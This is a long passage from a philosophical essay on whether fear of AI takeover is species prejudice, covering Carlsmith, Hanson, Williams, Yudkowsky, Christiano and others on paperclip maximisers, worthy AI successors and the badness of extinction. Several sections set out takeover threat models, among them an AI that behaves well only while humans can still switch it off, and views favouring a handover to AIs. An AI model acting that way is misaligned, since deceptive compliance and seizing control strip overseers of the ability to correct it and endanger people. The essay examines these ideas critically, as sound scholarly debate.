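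### An AI that kills everyone to make paperclips

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests checking whether the fear is about species by replacing the AIs in the story with humans who have equally different values. If a human dictator with an unbeatable army planned to kill everyone else and turn the planet into paperclips, people would be just as horrified, so their objection to the AI can't depend on its being a machine. Carlsmith thinks the underlying conflict is an old one, between agents with different values competing for power, and that whether the AI is conscious makes no difference to the story.

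Condemning the killing does not require giving humans extra weight. Under Singer's principle of equal consideration, 8 billion human lives count against one machine's interest in paperclips, if it has interests at all. But software can copy itself, and trillions of conscious copies that all longed for paperclips might outweigh us on a simple count. Carlsmith takes cases like this as a reason not to decide everything by adding up preferences. He also notes that a utilitarian with unlimited power would have much the same motive to kill us as the paperclip maximiser, since human bodies are not the most efficient way to turn matter into pleasure.

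A better answer is that killing people is wrong whoever replaces them. No court would excuse a man for killing his neighbours if he said he planned to raise an equal number of happier children. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that humanity will one day build minds that surpass it, but they too say that killing everyone who stands in the way of one's vision of the future is how supervillains behave.

In their supplement, they also answer the moral charge. They say that they care about the welfare of any mind, including one that runs on transistors and has values nothing like ours, and that they would hate to see humans create thinking machines only to enslave them. They oppose handing the world to a paperclip maximiser partly because it would leave no room for anyone else, human or not. They call this a "cosmic paradox of tolerance", since people who want a future with many kinds of minds can't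 give absolute power to a mind that would destroy all the others. The killing would be bad enough whether or not the future such an AI made contained anything of value.

Sutton has at times defended even a violent takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares quote him inviting people to imagine that AIs take over and kill us all, and then asking, "is it so bad?" He thought it arrogant to expect our form of life to last for ever. But one can agree that no species should expect to last for ever and still object to its members' deaths. In the later interview with Patel, Sutton said it was very important that change be voluntary rather than imposed on people. A paperclip maximiser that kills everyone fails that condition.

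The moral charge does apply to some plans for making AI safe. Yudkowsky once proposed that programmers who were very sure they could control an extremely advanced AI should have it do what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. He included everyone, not just the programmers, partly out of fairness. But the plan covers only humans, and Carlsmith questions that limit, since by then there may be AIs with moral status living alongside us. He says that leaving them out because they are not human "is actually species-ism", and that if having different values from ours were a reason to leave them out, it would also be a reason to leave out many humans.

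### Are AIs likely to be worse than future humans?

Carlsmith addresses Hanson's factual charge in a companion essay, *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* In Carlsmith's reconstruction of Hanson's argument, people fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to commit mass murder, overthrow governments and steal, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless. Hanson thinks both beliefs are false and concludes that the extra fear is arbitrary favouritism, which follows if he is right that they are false.

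In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, Hanson expects early AIs to share many of our values and habits because companies will design them to fit into jobs that humans now do. He expects their values then to drift along with ours for as long as AIs remain a minority of the economy. He thinks that law and competition do much more to keep the peace among humans than our partiality for one another does.

Carlsmith considers this objection under-argued in two places. First, an AI can do a human job well without wanting what a human in that job would want, just as a con man can be an excellent bank clerk until he robs the bank. Second, laws work because somebody can enforce them, and once AIs have most of the physical power, it is unclear who would make them respect anyone's property or life. Carlsmith adds that fear of those who are different is sometimes justified, for example when someone who likes murder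 is about to become powerful.

One reader of the essay replied that Carlsmith had missed part of Hanson's case. Clever people could band together against everyone else, but they don't, because they have little in common apart from being clever. AIs may likewise have no reason to act as a bloc, in which case future conflicts would be between mixed groups of humans and AIs. This is a good objection to stories in which all AIs conspire. It is less reassuring if a single AI outgrows every rival. Wars between divided AIs could also harm humans, as people have often suffered in wars between other powers.

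The other half of Hanson's argument, that future humans will be stranger than we expect, is stronger. He asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks failed to fill the future with people like themselves. Carlsmith answers that nearly everyone is glad to have their own values, and that even creatures who lived to maximise suffering would be glad nobody had prevented them from existing. A better test is whether the Greeks would approve of us after thinking it through. Perhaps we could convince Aristotle that slavery is wrong, and he would then be glad that later generations abolished it. But Hanson thinks reasoning has only modestly influenced how values change. If he is right, the Greeks might be appalled by us however long they thought about it, and we should expect to be appalled by our own descendants. That would be a reason to worry about our descendants too, but no reason to worry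 less about AI.

Carlsmith admits he finds this conclusion uncomfortable, because worrying about our descendants' values leads naturally to trying to control them. He distinguishes influencing who will exist from brainwashing someone. If a boulder is rolling towards a button that would create Sally, who will love only paperclips, and you divert it towards one that would create Bill, who won't, you have done nothing to Sally's mind. But he still feels there is something wrong with choosing the values of everyone who comes after us, and thinks people who work on AI safety should feel this too. Sutton's version of the worry is political. *Experience beats knowledge* (NUS News, 2025) reports him saying that many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control.

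The discomfort grows if one accepts Yudkowsky's view that value is fragile, so that a powerful agent whose goals differed even slightly from ours would produce a worthless world. In a further essay, Carlsmith points out that this argument applies to humans as well as machines. He has friends who would be content with a future that repeated one perfect experience for ever, which Yudkowsky regards as a future without value. Two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of pleasure might be paperclip maximisers to each other. If we followed the argument through, each of us could trust only our present self, since even reading a book might change us. Carlsmith doesn't attribute that conclusion to Yudkowsky, and he thinks that plenty of humans would create a far better future than a paperclip maximiser would. But anyone who uses the fragility of value to condemn AIs needs to explain why the same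 argument doesn't apply to our grandchildren.

There is a reason besides partiality to fear being killed by an AI more than by future humans. Children have very rarely turned on their parents' whole generation, however far cultures have drifted, although peoples have often slaughtered other peoples. Children depend on their parents and grow up loving some people of that generation. Nobody yet knows whether anything similar would restrain an AI. Hanson asked people why they trusted unaligned humans more than unaligned AIs. Most assumed that humans would share more of our values but could hardly say why. That weakens their answers, but the record of past generations is still some evidence that they are right.

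### Loyalty to one's own species

Some people who fear AI may simply be on the side of humans. The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought this needed no apology. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, explains and defends his argument in "The Human Prejudice". Williams starts from the idea that the universe has no standpoint from which anything, including human beings, could matter. He thinks it is enough that human beings matter to us.

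Singer and others would base moral concern on properties such as sentience or rationality instead of species membership. Williams asks why those properties should count. If they count because we care about them, then human beings count for the same reason. If they are simply better, the critic is assuming that some things matter more from the universe's point of view. In his own summary, reproduced in the University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*, Williams says that the accusation of prejudice itself tries to "project human attitudes onto the universe". This reply seems to apply to Sutton, who asks us to step aside from being human and "take the point of view of the universe".

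Williams then imagines aliens who are wiser and better than we are, and who conclude that the universe would be improved if they removed our prejudices or removed us. He thinks the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?", as quoted in Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011). Williams compares siding with humans to the loyalty people feel to a culture that a stronger one is trying to absorb. He knows that such loyalties have often come with lies and violence, and he doesn't claim that they are beyond criticism. But he distrusts the wish to justify humanity to some higher authority, and warns that "hopes for self-improvement can lie dangerously close to the risk of self-hatred".

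Singer's answer to the question, as Grau quotes it, is "I'm on the side that does what is right." Singer finds it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could see no alternative to removing our species. But if one did, and removing us really would prevent much greater injustice and misery, he thinks we should resist the tribal instinct and accept the verdict. Williams would presumably reply that Singer's idea of what is right also comes from human beings, so it isn't a neutral standard for judging between humans and aliens. That seems correct, but people can still use standards of human origin to criticise humans, as they do when they object to cruelty towards animals.

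This disagreement matters little for the paperclip maximiser, which is nothing like the wise judge in Singer's answer. Singer and Williams could both fight the maximiser with a clear conscience, though they would disagree about a successor that really was better than us.

Even there, Williams's argument may give less support to favouring humans over AIs than it first appears to. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objects that biological species is an arbitrary thing to care about. He imagines discovering that half the people we know have bodies based on silicon instead of carbon, and thinks we wouldn't much mind. Grau replies that Williams means "human" in the everyday sense, not the biological one, so we would still regard the silicon people as human. If so, AIs that grew up in human families and institutions might come to count as human too, and loyalty to humanity would then include them.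 Williams also thought speciesism differed importantly from racism because oppressed people eventually speak for themselves and animals never will, but AIs may well be able to.

### A peaceful handover over centuries

Now suppose that AIs kill nobody. Over three centuries they do more and more of the world's work, people have fewer children, and the last humans die comfortably of old age. Some people would still find this dreadful, and partiality towards humans explains their reaction much more plausibly than it explains concern about an AI that kills everyone.

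Carlsmith describes a similar case about humans. A sect of people who love paperclips appears in the 1960s. They are kind and scrupulously law-abiding, and they spend their spare money on paperclips, which they stack in their gardens. They work harder and cooperate better than everyone else. They gradually come to own most of the economy without cheating anybody, and everyone can see that most future resources will go into paperclips. Other people keep their rights and have ample space for their own projects.

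Carlsmith thinks it would be a catastrophic waste to turn nearly everything within reach into paperclips, but he insists that this would be a different kind of wrong from murder and would justify different responses. If you have to, you may kill five people who break into your house to kill you, but you may not run over five people who are blocking the road to the hospital, even if you are dying. An AI that attacks us is like the intruders. A law-abiding AI successor is more like a rival country racing ours to settle empty land, which we may compete with but not attack. Someone who would use violence to stop a peaceful handover to AIs, but not to stop a human sect from taking over in the same way and making the same paperclips, is treating AIs worse because they are AIs.

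The factual charge is also harder to answer here. By assumption, the AIs respect people's lives and property, so the best reason for fearing them more than our descendants no longer applies. Their values will still be strange to us, but Hanson can fairly say that human values three hundred years from now will be strange too. Someone who objects to the machines in particular would have to argue that machine lives would be worth less than human lives, for example because machines feel nothing.

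If the AIs do feel and their lives go well, whether the handover is a loss depends on how strong partiality is. In two of Greaves and MacAskill's scenarios, the Earth supports 10^10 lives a century without digital minds and 10^14 with them. If we borrow those figures for a human future and an AI future, there would be 10,000 AI lives for every human life. On an impersonal view, the human future would be better only if each AI life counted for less than 1/10,000 of a human one. At 1/500, the lowest weight Mogensen thought kinship could justify, the AI future would still count for twenty times as much as the human one.

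A person-affecting view gives a different result, because such a slow handover takes almost nothing from people alive today except their hope that humanity will continue, which Scheffler thinks gives much of what we do its point. There is nothing shameful about that hope. People can want their language to survive without believing it is better than others. They can speak it to their children and pay for schools that teach it, but they may not silence their neighbours. Partiality towards humans seems acceptable on similar terms. It gives people a reason to go on having children and to keep some of the world for them, but a much weaker reason than they have to prevent a massacre.

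However, nobody could be sure in advance that a handover would stay peaceful. Carlsmith has to stipulate that his paperclip lovers will go on obeying the law once they are in charge. Bostrom's factory AI behaves well while people can still switch it off, so during that time it would look just like a worthy successor. A person may oppose a gradual handover out of fear that the AI will kill people once nobody can stop it, and that fear requires no partiality towards humans.

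## Whether a future without humans would be worse from any other standpoint

Almost everyone would condemn an AI for killing 8 billion people. The universe it made afterwards is harder to judge, because no humans would be left to object to it. A paperclip maximiser would rank a universe full of paperclips above every alternative, and a critic can ask why our low opinion of that universe should outweigh the machine's preference for it.

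In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that a future not shaped by goals inherited in detail from human morality will contain "almost nothing of worth". An imaginary opponent calls this bigoted and says he would be content with a galaxy full of agents quite unlike us who find value in their own goals. Yudkowsky replies that he would too. If things go well, he expects strange beings living lives he could never understand. But only some humans want a galaxy like that, and he thinks it won't come about unless something that wants it is shaping the future.

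Yudkowsky removes one part of human values at a time to show how easily value could disappear. A mind with every human value except boredom might replay a single excellent experience forever. A mind that wanted to feel it was making discoveries or helping a friend, but didn't care whether any of it was real, would settle for the feeling. A mind that cared about discoveries but not about experience might fill the universe with science that nobody enjoyed, although he says he isn't certain such a mind is possible.

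Yudkowsky argues that a mind can succeed without getting bored. Boredom makes us try new things, which he says is useful only while there is enough left to learn. Someone with a thousand dinners left to eat in a town with ten restaurants, who cared only about the total quality of the food, would try each restaurant a few times and then go to the best one every night. Most possible goal-seekers would behave like this diner. He considers wanting novelty for its own sake a quirk that evolution happened to give us.

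This is a good argument that minds with other goals would seldom make a future we would admire. It doesn't prove that our standards are the right ones, and Yudkowsky himself says that the standard for telling improvement from decay exists only in human brains. The critic may take that as an admission that paperclips are bad only by human standards. That is true in the sense that humans are doing the judging, but the standards humans hold need not be about humans. A Norwegian's opposition to torture, for example, applies to the torture of Danes as much as to the torture of Norwegians. Aliens and AIs could likewise benefit from the human wish for a universe in which many kinds of minds live good lives.

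It seems more useful to ask whether a universe of paperclips would go well for anyone in it than to count how many possible agents would object to it. Counting doesn't help because a machine that wanted only staples would think a universe full of happy people just as worthless as one full of paperclips.

### Whether the machine feels anything

*Morally valuable post-human futures?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers what follows if happiness is simply a satisfied reward function, the measure of success that a system tries to increase. A paperclip maximiser would then be happy whenever it made paperclips. The post gives a simpler case, an electrical switch with two positions labelled "pleasure" and "pain". Few people would think that moving the switch to "pleasure" does anybody any good.

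Some theories of wellbeing allow for benefits that nobody feels. They hold that getting what we want, or having knowledge and friendships, is good for us apart from any experience it brings. Erler tests this idea in *AI Successors Worth Creating?* by imagining that we were offered extra years of life as a kind of sleepwalker, unaware of what we were doing. He thinks few of us would accept, even if we acquired encyclopaedic knowledge or became brilliant at chess. He also imagines a world where unconscious systems like AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, keep advancing science and culture with nobody there to notice. He doubts that such a world would contain much of value.

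Someone who thinks a benefit need not be felt could point to a mother who wants her children to do well after her death. If they do, something she cared about seems to have gone right, although she will never know. But the mother was conscious, and her children are too. An unconscious maximiser has a goal only in the sense that its behaviour reliably leads to paperclips, and people who value satisfied desires can consistently say that this isn't the kind of desire they meant.

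If the maximiser is conscious and enjoys its work, its future contains something good. How much depends on how many happy minds there are and how long they last. But the machine's goal is to make paperclips, so it has no reason to create more minds than production requires. Once it has used up the available material, it would serve that goal better by turning most of its own hardware into paperclips, perhaps keeping a few happy minds to protect the stock.

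A future without humans could also be worse than an empty universe. Pain presumably evolved because it is an effective way of controlling behaviour. An AI that didn't care about suffering, even one that wasn't conscious itself, might build vast numbers of conscious workers that felt pain if that was the most efficient way to make them work.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who separates two properties that are easy to confuse. An AI may be able to suffer, in which case we should not mistreat it, and it may want things that would be good for the world if it got them. A conscious paperclip maximiser would have only the first property. We might owe it a decent life and even some paperclips, as we would owe a human with the same obsession, but we would not owe it control of the galaxy.

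It is hard to know which experiences are good when a mind differs greatly from ours. The forum poster proposes valuing other minds to the extent that their experience resembles human experience, and admits an unpleasant consequence, that an American should regard someone in sub-Saharan Africa as slightly less conscious than a fellow American. A commenter added that aliens who had never felt pain could use the same rule to conclude that torturing humans was harmless. Similarity to us is useful evidence that a being feels something, but using it to measure how much those feelings matter brings back the partiality that critics complain about.

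### Animals and other civilisations

Animals would die too, since their bodies and habitats are also material for paperclips. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, distinguish a catastrophe that kills only humans from one that kills every creature capable of feeling. If a virus killed only humans, the surviving animals would still have lives of some value, and their descendants might one day become self-aware. A paperclip maximiser would rule this out, so someone who cared about elephants but not humans would still have good reason to fear it.

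Many animals might be better off without us, because factory farms would close and forests would grow back. Some environmentalists want humanity to die out for this reason. But animals would have to outlive us to benefit, and a paperclip maximiser would kill them too. The only animals better off would be those whose lives are so miserable that an early death would be a mercy, as may be true of many caged hens.

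If there is life elsewhere, an AI that spreads through space would eventually threaten it as well. Few other disasters that could begin on Earth would give other civilisations a reason to object. If humanity destroyed itself in a nuclear war, for example, they would lose little except the chance to meet us. A paperclip maximiser, however, might take their planets apart, or use up the planets where they would otherwise have evolved.

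### An argument for not worrying either way

*The AGI Optimist's Dilemma*, a short forum post, suggests that we need not worry, whether or not human welfare has objective worth. If it has none, the universe is no worse without us, and it does not matter whether it contains flourishing humans, suffering chickens or paperclips. If human welfare does have objective worth, a mind far beyond ours should discover this, because it would be odd for such a mind to understand nearly everything except ethics. It would then stop turning valuable beings into worthless objects.

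A reply to the post argues, much as Williams does, that our survival can still be important to us even if nothing has objective worth. In that case, worrying about extinction can't be an objective mistake either. A comment on *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* adds that denying objective morality is closer to saying that rocks have no morality than to saying that nothing matters. On this view, an AI is a "fancy thinking rock" that would have no morality unless people gave it some, so disbelief in objective value is a reason to worry more about AI.

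Suppose there are moral truths. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky recalls believing in 1997 that we would therefore be safe, because any superintelligence would understand what was right better than we could and would automatically do it. He had an elaborate argument for setting aside cases in which a superintelligence was not motivated to take any particular action. He later decided that he had confused what is right with what would persuade every possible mind.

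The best argument for his old view compares ethics with mathematics. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* observes that an AI could hardly take over the world without knowing calculus. Mathematical truths are not physical objects, so the AI must be able to discover abstract truths. If moral truths are also abstract, it should be able to discover them too. This seems right as far as it goes, and language models already discuss ethics about as fluently as they discuss other subjects.

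But an agent can know what is right without wanting to do it. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung accepts that a superintelligence might give the best answers in the world to moral questions and write excellent ethics papers. If its only final goal is paperclips, it still has no motive to act on those answers. It could reconsider its goal, but instrumental convergence gives it a reason not to.

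Humans sometimes change their deepest goals after thinking about them. Dung suggests that an AI's final goal may be more like our need for food and oxygen, which reflection doesn't remove. He also points to reinforcement learning, which trains a system to earn as much reward as it can. Programmers can reward a system for almost anything, however pointless, and it can become very good at earning that reward. Dung leaves open whether this would hold for a system that can solve a wide range of complex real-world problems. The philosopher Peter Railton has argued that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to understand the world may depend on each other, and cites the mental deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If Railton is right, an AI with a pointless goal would be harder to build by accident, though not impossible.

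Another argument linking knowledge to motivation relies on moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is thereby motivated to do it. If internalism is true and there are moral truths that a superintelligence would know, it seems the superintelligence must want to act on them. Dung cites a 2020 survey of specialists in the foundations of ethics, in which about 65% accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If these opinions were unrelated, around 27% would hold both. The real share is probably lower, because believers in objective moral truths are more likely to reject internalism.

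Even internalists should not feel safe, because internalism is a claim about when we may call something a sincere moral judgement. Suppose a professor of ethics gives excellent moral advice but never feels the slightest inclination to follow it. Internalists accept that such a person could exist, but say that the professor isn't really making moral judgements, perhaps because the professor uses the words without fully meaning them. Likewise, they can accept that a superintelligence could announce that killing is wrong and then kill everyone by turning them into paperclips. They would only have to deny that it had made a sincere moral judgement.

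Human survival might not be morally better, either. Dung notes that if humanity's extinction were morally good, a perfectly moral superintelligence might bring it about, and we probably ought not to resist. People who expect a superintelligence to discover the moral truth and spare us are also assuming that sparing us is morally right.

### Three positions on extinction

Philosophers also disagree about what would be bad if AI wiped us out. Émile Torres distinguishes three positions in a 2025 article, which Vilaça (2026) criticises in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*. Torres's classification separates the process of going extinct from the condition of being extinct, much as we separate dying from being dead. Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad if it involved suffering or early death, but philosophers disagree about whether being extinct would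 also be bad.

- **Equivalence views** treat being extinct as neither good nor bad. Extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and deaths that lead to it.
- **Further-loss views** count being extinct as an additional loss, for example because later people will never live or because nobody will finish what earlier generations began.
- **Pro-extinctionist views** hold that being extinct would be better than continuing to exist.

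The differences are clearest if the AI could end humanity in several ways.

| What the AI does | Equivalence | Further loss | Pro-extinctionist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuades everyone, by honest argument, not to have children | Not bad | Very bad | An improvement |
| Kills everyone instantly and painlessly | Very bad, unless Epicurus was right about death | Very bad, largely because of what is lost afterwards | Usually wrong to do, but the result is an improvement |
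| Kills everyone violently | Extremely bad | Even worse | Terrible to live through, but the result is an improvement |

Parfit's comparison of peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone is a good test of which view someone holds. With 8 billion people, the last 1% is 80 million. On an equivalence view, those deaths add about a hundredth to the total. Parfit thought the step from 99% to 100% was far greater than the step from peace to 99%, because it also destroys everything humanity could still have become.

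Torres leans towards an equivalence view but still thinks extinction by AI would be unimaginably terrible. The last people would also suffer in a way that victims of other disasters don't, because they could not console themselves with the thought that life would go on.

Pro-extinctionists come closest to seeing a universe of paperclips as an improvement. The philosopher David Benatar argues that existence brings both pleasure and pain, while non-existence avoids the pain and deprives nobody of the pleasure. If he is right, a universe of unfeeling paperclips seems better than one with people in it. But Benatar accepts extinction only if it is voluntary, by people choosing not to have children, and most pro-extinctionists agree that killing everyone would be wrong. They also have more reason than most people to fear an AI that might create workers who suffer. So even people who would prefer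 an empty universe should usually want to stop a paperclip maximiser.

Vilaça thinks the classification may be useful as an introduction but complains that Torres never explains why these are the main positions. He also objects that Torres declares the existing philosophical work inadequate after citing very little of it, and builds the discussion on imagined scenarios instead of evidence. The complaints about citations and evidence seem fair. The classification is easier to defend, because being extinct must be worse than continuing to exist, better, or neither, and each position corresponds to one of these answers. The evidence affects how much we should worry about the scenario, but not which answer is correct.

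Part of the dispute is about Vilaça's own earlier article with Andrea Lavazza, which Torres had cited as exploring a kind of "digital eugenics". Vilaça replies that the two of them never proposed replacing humanity, and only asked what could be saved if extinction were already unavoidable.

### What a worthy successor would need

Some people want AI to take over from us. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium about creating a "Worthy Successor", where the former congressman Brad Carson protested that AI could simply remain a tool. The British cosmologist Martin Rees sees humanity as a stepping stone to a new form of intelligence. His interview with The Trajectory is titled *If They’re Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, but a paperclip maximiser might well not be conscious.

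Lavazza and Vilaça propose, more modestly, that if runaway climate change or an incurable virus were about to wipe out humanity, we could leave behind humanoid robots to carry on what was best in us. Some would imitate particular people, with their memories, manners and tastes, and others would have a typical human psychology. Lavazza and Vilaça would prefer conscious robots but argue that unconscious ones would still preserve part of what matters. They could add to knowledge and treat one another well, and they might even restart life from chemicals and guide its evolution towards beings like us.

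Erler compares the proposal to an insurance policy and agrees that ignoring the worst case would be irresponsible. But he doubts, based on his sleepwalker example, that unconscious robots would preserve much, and he thinks the case for creating successors is far stronger if they can feel. The proposal is also poor insurance against AI itself. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of robots might resist a rogue superintelligence, but Erler points out that if we had friendly machines that powerful, we would expect them to save us too.

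Lavazza and Vilaça also suggest that the rogue AI could itself be a "super-successor", since humans made and educated it. They compare it to Cain, who killed his brother and had both good and bad descendants. Erler finds this unlikely for the kind of AI people usually fear, which its designers built as a tool. He gives the example of a machine that infects everyone with cancer to find a cure as quickly as possible. The fact that humans gave such a machine its goal is a poor reason to let it take our place.

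Christiano offers a stricter test. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an AI that does what we want. If extinction is worth 0 and a future with an AI that does what we want is worth 1, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor's future would have to be worth at least 0.9.

Christiano thinks some AIs with goals of their own would deserve the future. He imagines simulating the evolution of another civilisation and handing the world over to it. If every civilisation did the same, they would in effect be exchanging homes, which seems better for everyone than each running a 10% risk of extinction. Selfish civilisations could exploit the arrangement by accepting a new home without giving up their own, so every civilisation would have to test whether the one it had simulated would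 make the same offer. He admits that the plan is wildly impractical. It suggests only that an AI could deserve the future without sharing our goals, if it is roughly as decent as we are and came about in roughly the same way.

Christiano guessed, with very little confidence, that finding good successors could recover about 25% of the value we would lose by building AIs that don't do what we want. That would reduce *L*, the size of the loss, by a quarter, which is small compared with the disagreements about how probable the loss is. The guess concerns what happens to the rest of the universe and leaves out the people who would die on Earth. Even if we knew how to build an AI that was probably a good successor, he would prefer one that does what we want, because we could then take our time and hand over later.

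Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, is more in favour of handing control to AIs. The pseudonymous author expects AIs to become wiser and kinder than people, and guesses that a future without their guidance would achieve less than 1% of the value of the best one. The author thinks AIs should find and follow moral truths if there are any, and otherwise act like a parliament in which each moral theory has seats in proportion to how many people would accept it after careful thought. On this view, a large part of the harm from a paperclip maximiser would be losing the chance to put something better than ourselves in charge.

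Even so, Bentham's Bulldog would hand over only to AIs that had made good decisions when less was at stake and were willing to change their values when they met a better argument. There would also have to be strong evidence that they were not secretly scheming. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander also wants the AIs to be conscious, and to be many distinct individuals with an interest in art, science and philosophy.

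A paperclip maximiser might happen to be conscious, but it meets almost none of the other criteria on these lists. It would study science only as far as that helped it make paperclips, and it would have no use for art. Its copies would all want the same thing, so they would differ little from one another. No moral argument would change its goal, and it would behave well in the trials only for as long as it needed to.

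Real AIs may be harder to dismiss. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that many people expect little good from AIs with their own goals mainly because they picture a paperclip maximiser. Christiano thinks it is no better supported to take the opposite view and picture AIs as our children. He suggests we might equally compare them to the companies we create, and imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of something like profit.

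## The objection that the concern comes from psychology, not evidence

People picture machines nobody has built as children, companies or paperclip maximisers, and the picture they have in mind can affect how frightened they are. Some critics think the fear of an AI takeover comes mostly from such pictures. They attribute it to films, human instincts, the habits of Silicon Valley or old religious ideas, and think evidence about AI has little to do with it. If they are right, most worried people overestimate *p*, the probability of the catastrophe.

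### Vivid threats and a limited supply of worry

Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, accept that a hostile superintelligence is possible and perhaps even imminent, but suspect that we worry about it more than we should. The sociologist Max Weber used "charisma" for a quality that makes people treat someone as having exceptional powers, and Agar and Vilaça apply the word to dangers. They compare threats to humanity with endangered animals, among which people care a great deal about the Siberian tiger and very little about the sandy blind mole-rat. Skynet, the computer system that launches a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films, is like the tiger, and climate change is like the mole-rat.

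The psychologist Elke Weber argues that we have a "finite pool of worry". Attention is limited, she says, so a new fear tends to draw some of it away from older ones. Agar and Vilaça think Skynet gets too much attention because it is charismatic, leaving too little for the climate, the next pandemic and the workers whom AI displaces. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* made a similar point about the "wonderful stories" in books by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark. The stories make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that doesn't mean it poses the greatest risk.

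Agar and Vilaça distinguish two kinds of cause for a change in how much people worry. An intrinsic cause is new evidence about the danger, and an extrinsic cause is anything else. In the television series *The Last of Us*, a mutated fungus infects people and destroys civilisation. Viewers began to wonder whether this could happen, although no known species in the fungus's genus infects mammals. The series was an extrinsic cause for worry, whereas a scientific paper documenting infections in mice would be an intrinsic one. Agar and Vilaça think ChatGPT was an intrinsic cause for worrying a bit more about AI, but that part of the recent increase in worry has extrinsic causes.

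They don't say how large that part is, and they state that they offer no estimate of how likely a hostile superintelligence is or how soon it might come. This is a serious gap, because nobody can tell whether people worry too much without knowing how much worry the danger deserves. Suppose public worry about AI stood at 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, and films accounted for half of it. People would be too worried if the evidence justified a 2, but not worried enough if it justified a 7, even though films had raised their level of worry.

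Agar and Vilaça accept this reasoning for climate change. *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) showed a sudden ice age that climate scientists don't take seriously, but it drew attention to a real problem. They also mention *Contagion*, a 2011 film about a pandemic. Anyone who started worrying about pandemics after watching it had an extrinsic cause for that worry, and a pandemic began less than ten years later.

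They do give one reason for thinking Skynet far-fetched. Language models learn from text on the internet, and America's nuclear launch codes are unlikely to be on Reddit or Wikipedia. This counts against the Skynet scenario, but a paperclip maximiser would not need the codes if it could find another way to kill people.

### Human instincts, company habits and the end of the world

Steven Pinker's complaint about "alpha-male psychology" rests on the claim that human intelligence comes with a drive to dominate because it evolved through natural selection, which is a competition. Engineers design AI, however, and he sees no reason why a machine that is good at solving problems should also want power. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) found that six of the chains of reasoning that guests on the Lex Fridman podcast gave for optimism included the argument that AI lacks dangerous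 drives because people design it.

This is a fair criticism of Skynet, but the paperclip maximiser takes control because that lets it make more paperclips, not because it wants to dominate anyone. Someone can reject this reasoning, known as instrumental convergence, but it doesn't depend on giving the machine human emotions. It is also only partly true that engineers design modern AI. They choose the training method and the data, but the system's behaviour emerges from training, partly by imitating human writing. Koçak and colleagues found that optimists and pessimists disagree mainly about this. Optimists tend to see AI as an artefact whose makers can anticipate what it will do, while pessimists tend to see it as a process that can surprise its makers.

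The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang thinks people have projected the behaviour of companies onto machines. In a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, he discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI that wants only to pick strawberries and so covers the world in strawberry fields. Chiang observed that technology companies already behave like this, growing as fast as they can regardless of the damage. He suggested that when their executives try to imagine a superintelligence, they imagine unrestrained capitalism. In his view, the companies and the imagined AI both lack insight, the ability to step back and ask whether the goal is worth pursuing.

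Chiang may well have explained why the story appeals to executives, but his explanation accounts less well for its origin, since a philosopher and a writer on AI risk wrote the early versions. His comparison between companies and the maximiser can also support the concern. If companies made up of people with consciences can do great harm in pursuit of a narrow target, that is some evidence that a machine without a conscience could too. The evidence is limited because companies need workers and customers and have to obey the law, whereas the imagined maximiser eventually needs nobody.

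Other critics compare the concern to a religion. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, defends the concern against several dismissals of this kind. The paper cites a Washington Post article in which critics said that claims about an AI apocalypse "sound closer to a religion than research". The claims do resemble a religion, with a being of unlimited power, a choice between paradise and destruction, and a small group who saw it coming.

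But the history fits this objection less well. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* that many religious traditions describe a catastrophe that passes, after which humanity goes on. Thinkers did not begin to assess whether our species might end for good until the Enlightenment, as they developed geoscience, demography and the study of probability.

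Past false alarms are a better reason for doubt than the resemblance to religion. Agar and Vilaça note that some people in 1910 feared what would happen when the Earth passed through the tail of Halley's Comet, and that there was less of this fear when the comet returned in 1986. A long record of failed predictions should make us careful about the next one. But it can't settle the matter, because anyone alive to examine the record will find that every past prediction of human extinction was wrong, even if the risk was considerable.

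### The debunking argument

All these explanations can serve as the first premise of the same argument, with *C* standing for the film, the instinct, the business habit or the religious idea:

1. People believe that AI could wipe out humanity because of *C*.
2. *C* has no connection with whether AI could wipe out humanity.
3. So their belief is unjustified.

Philosophers call this a debunking argument. It concludes that a belief is unjustified, which is a weaker claim than that the belief is false. Richard Joyce gives the example of a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. If you discovered that your belief came entirely from such a pill, you should stop being confident that Napoleon lost, but you should not conclude that he won. If you then read in an encyclopaedia that he lost, you could believe it again, this time with good reason.

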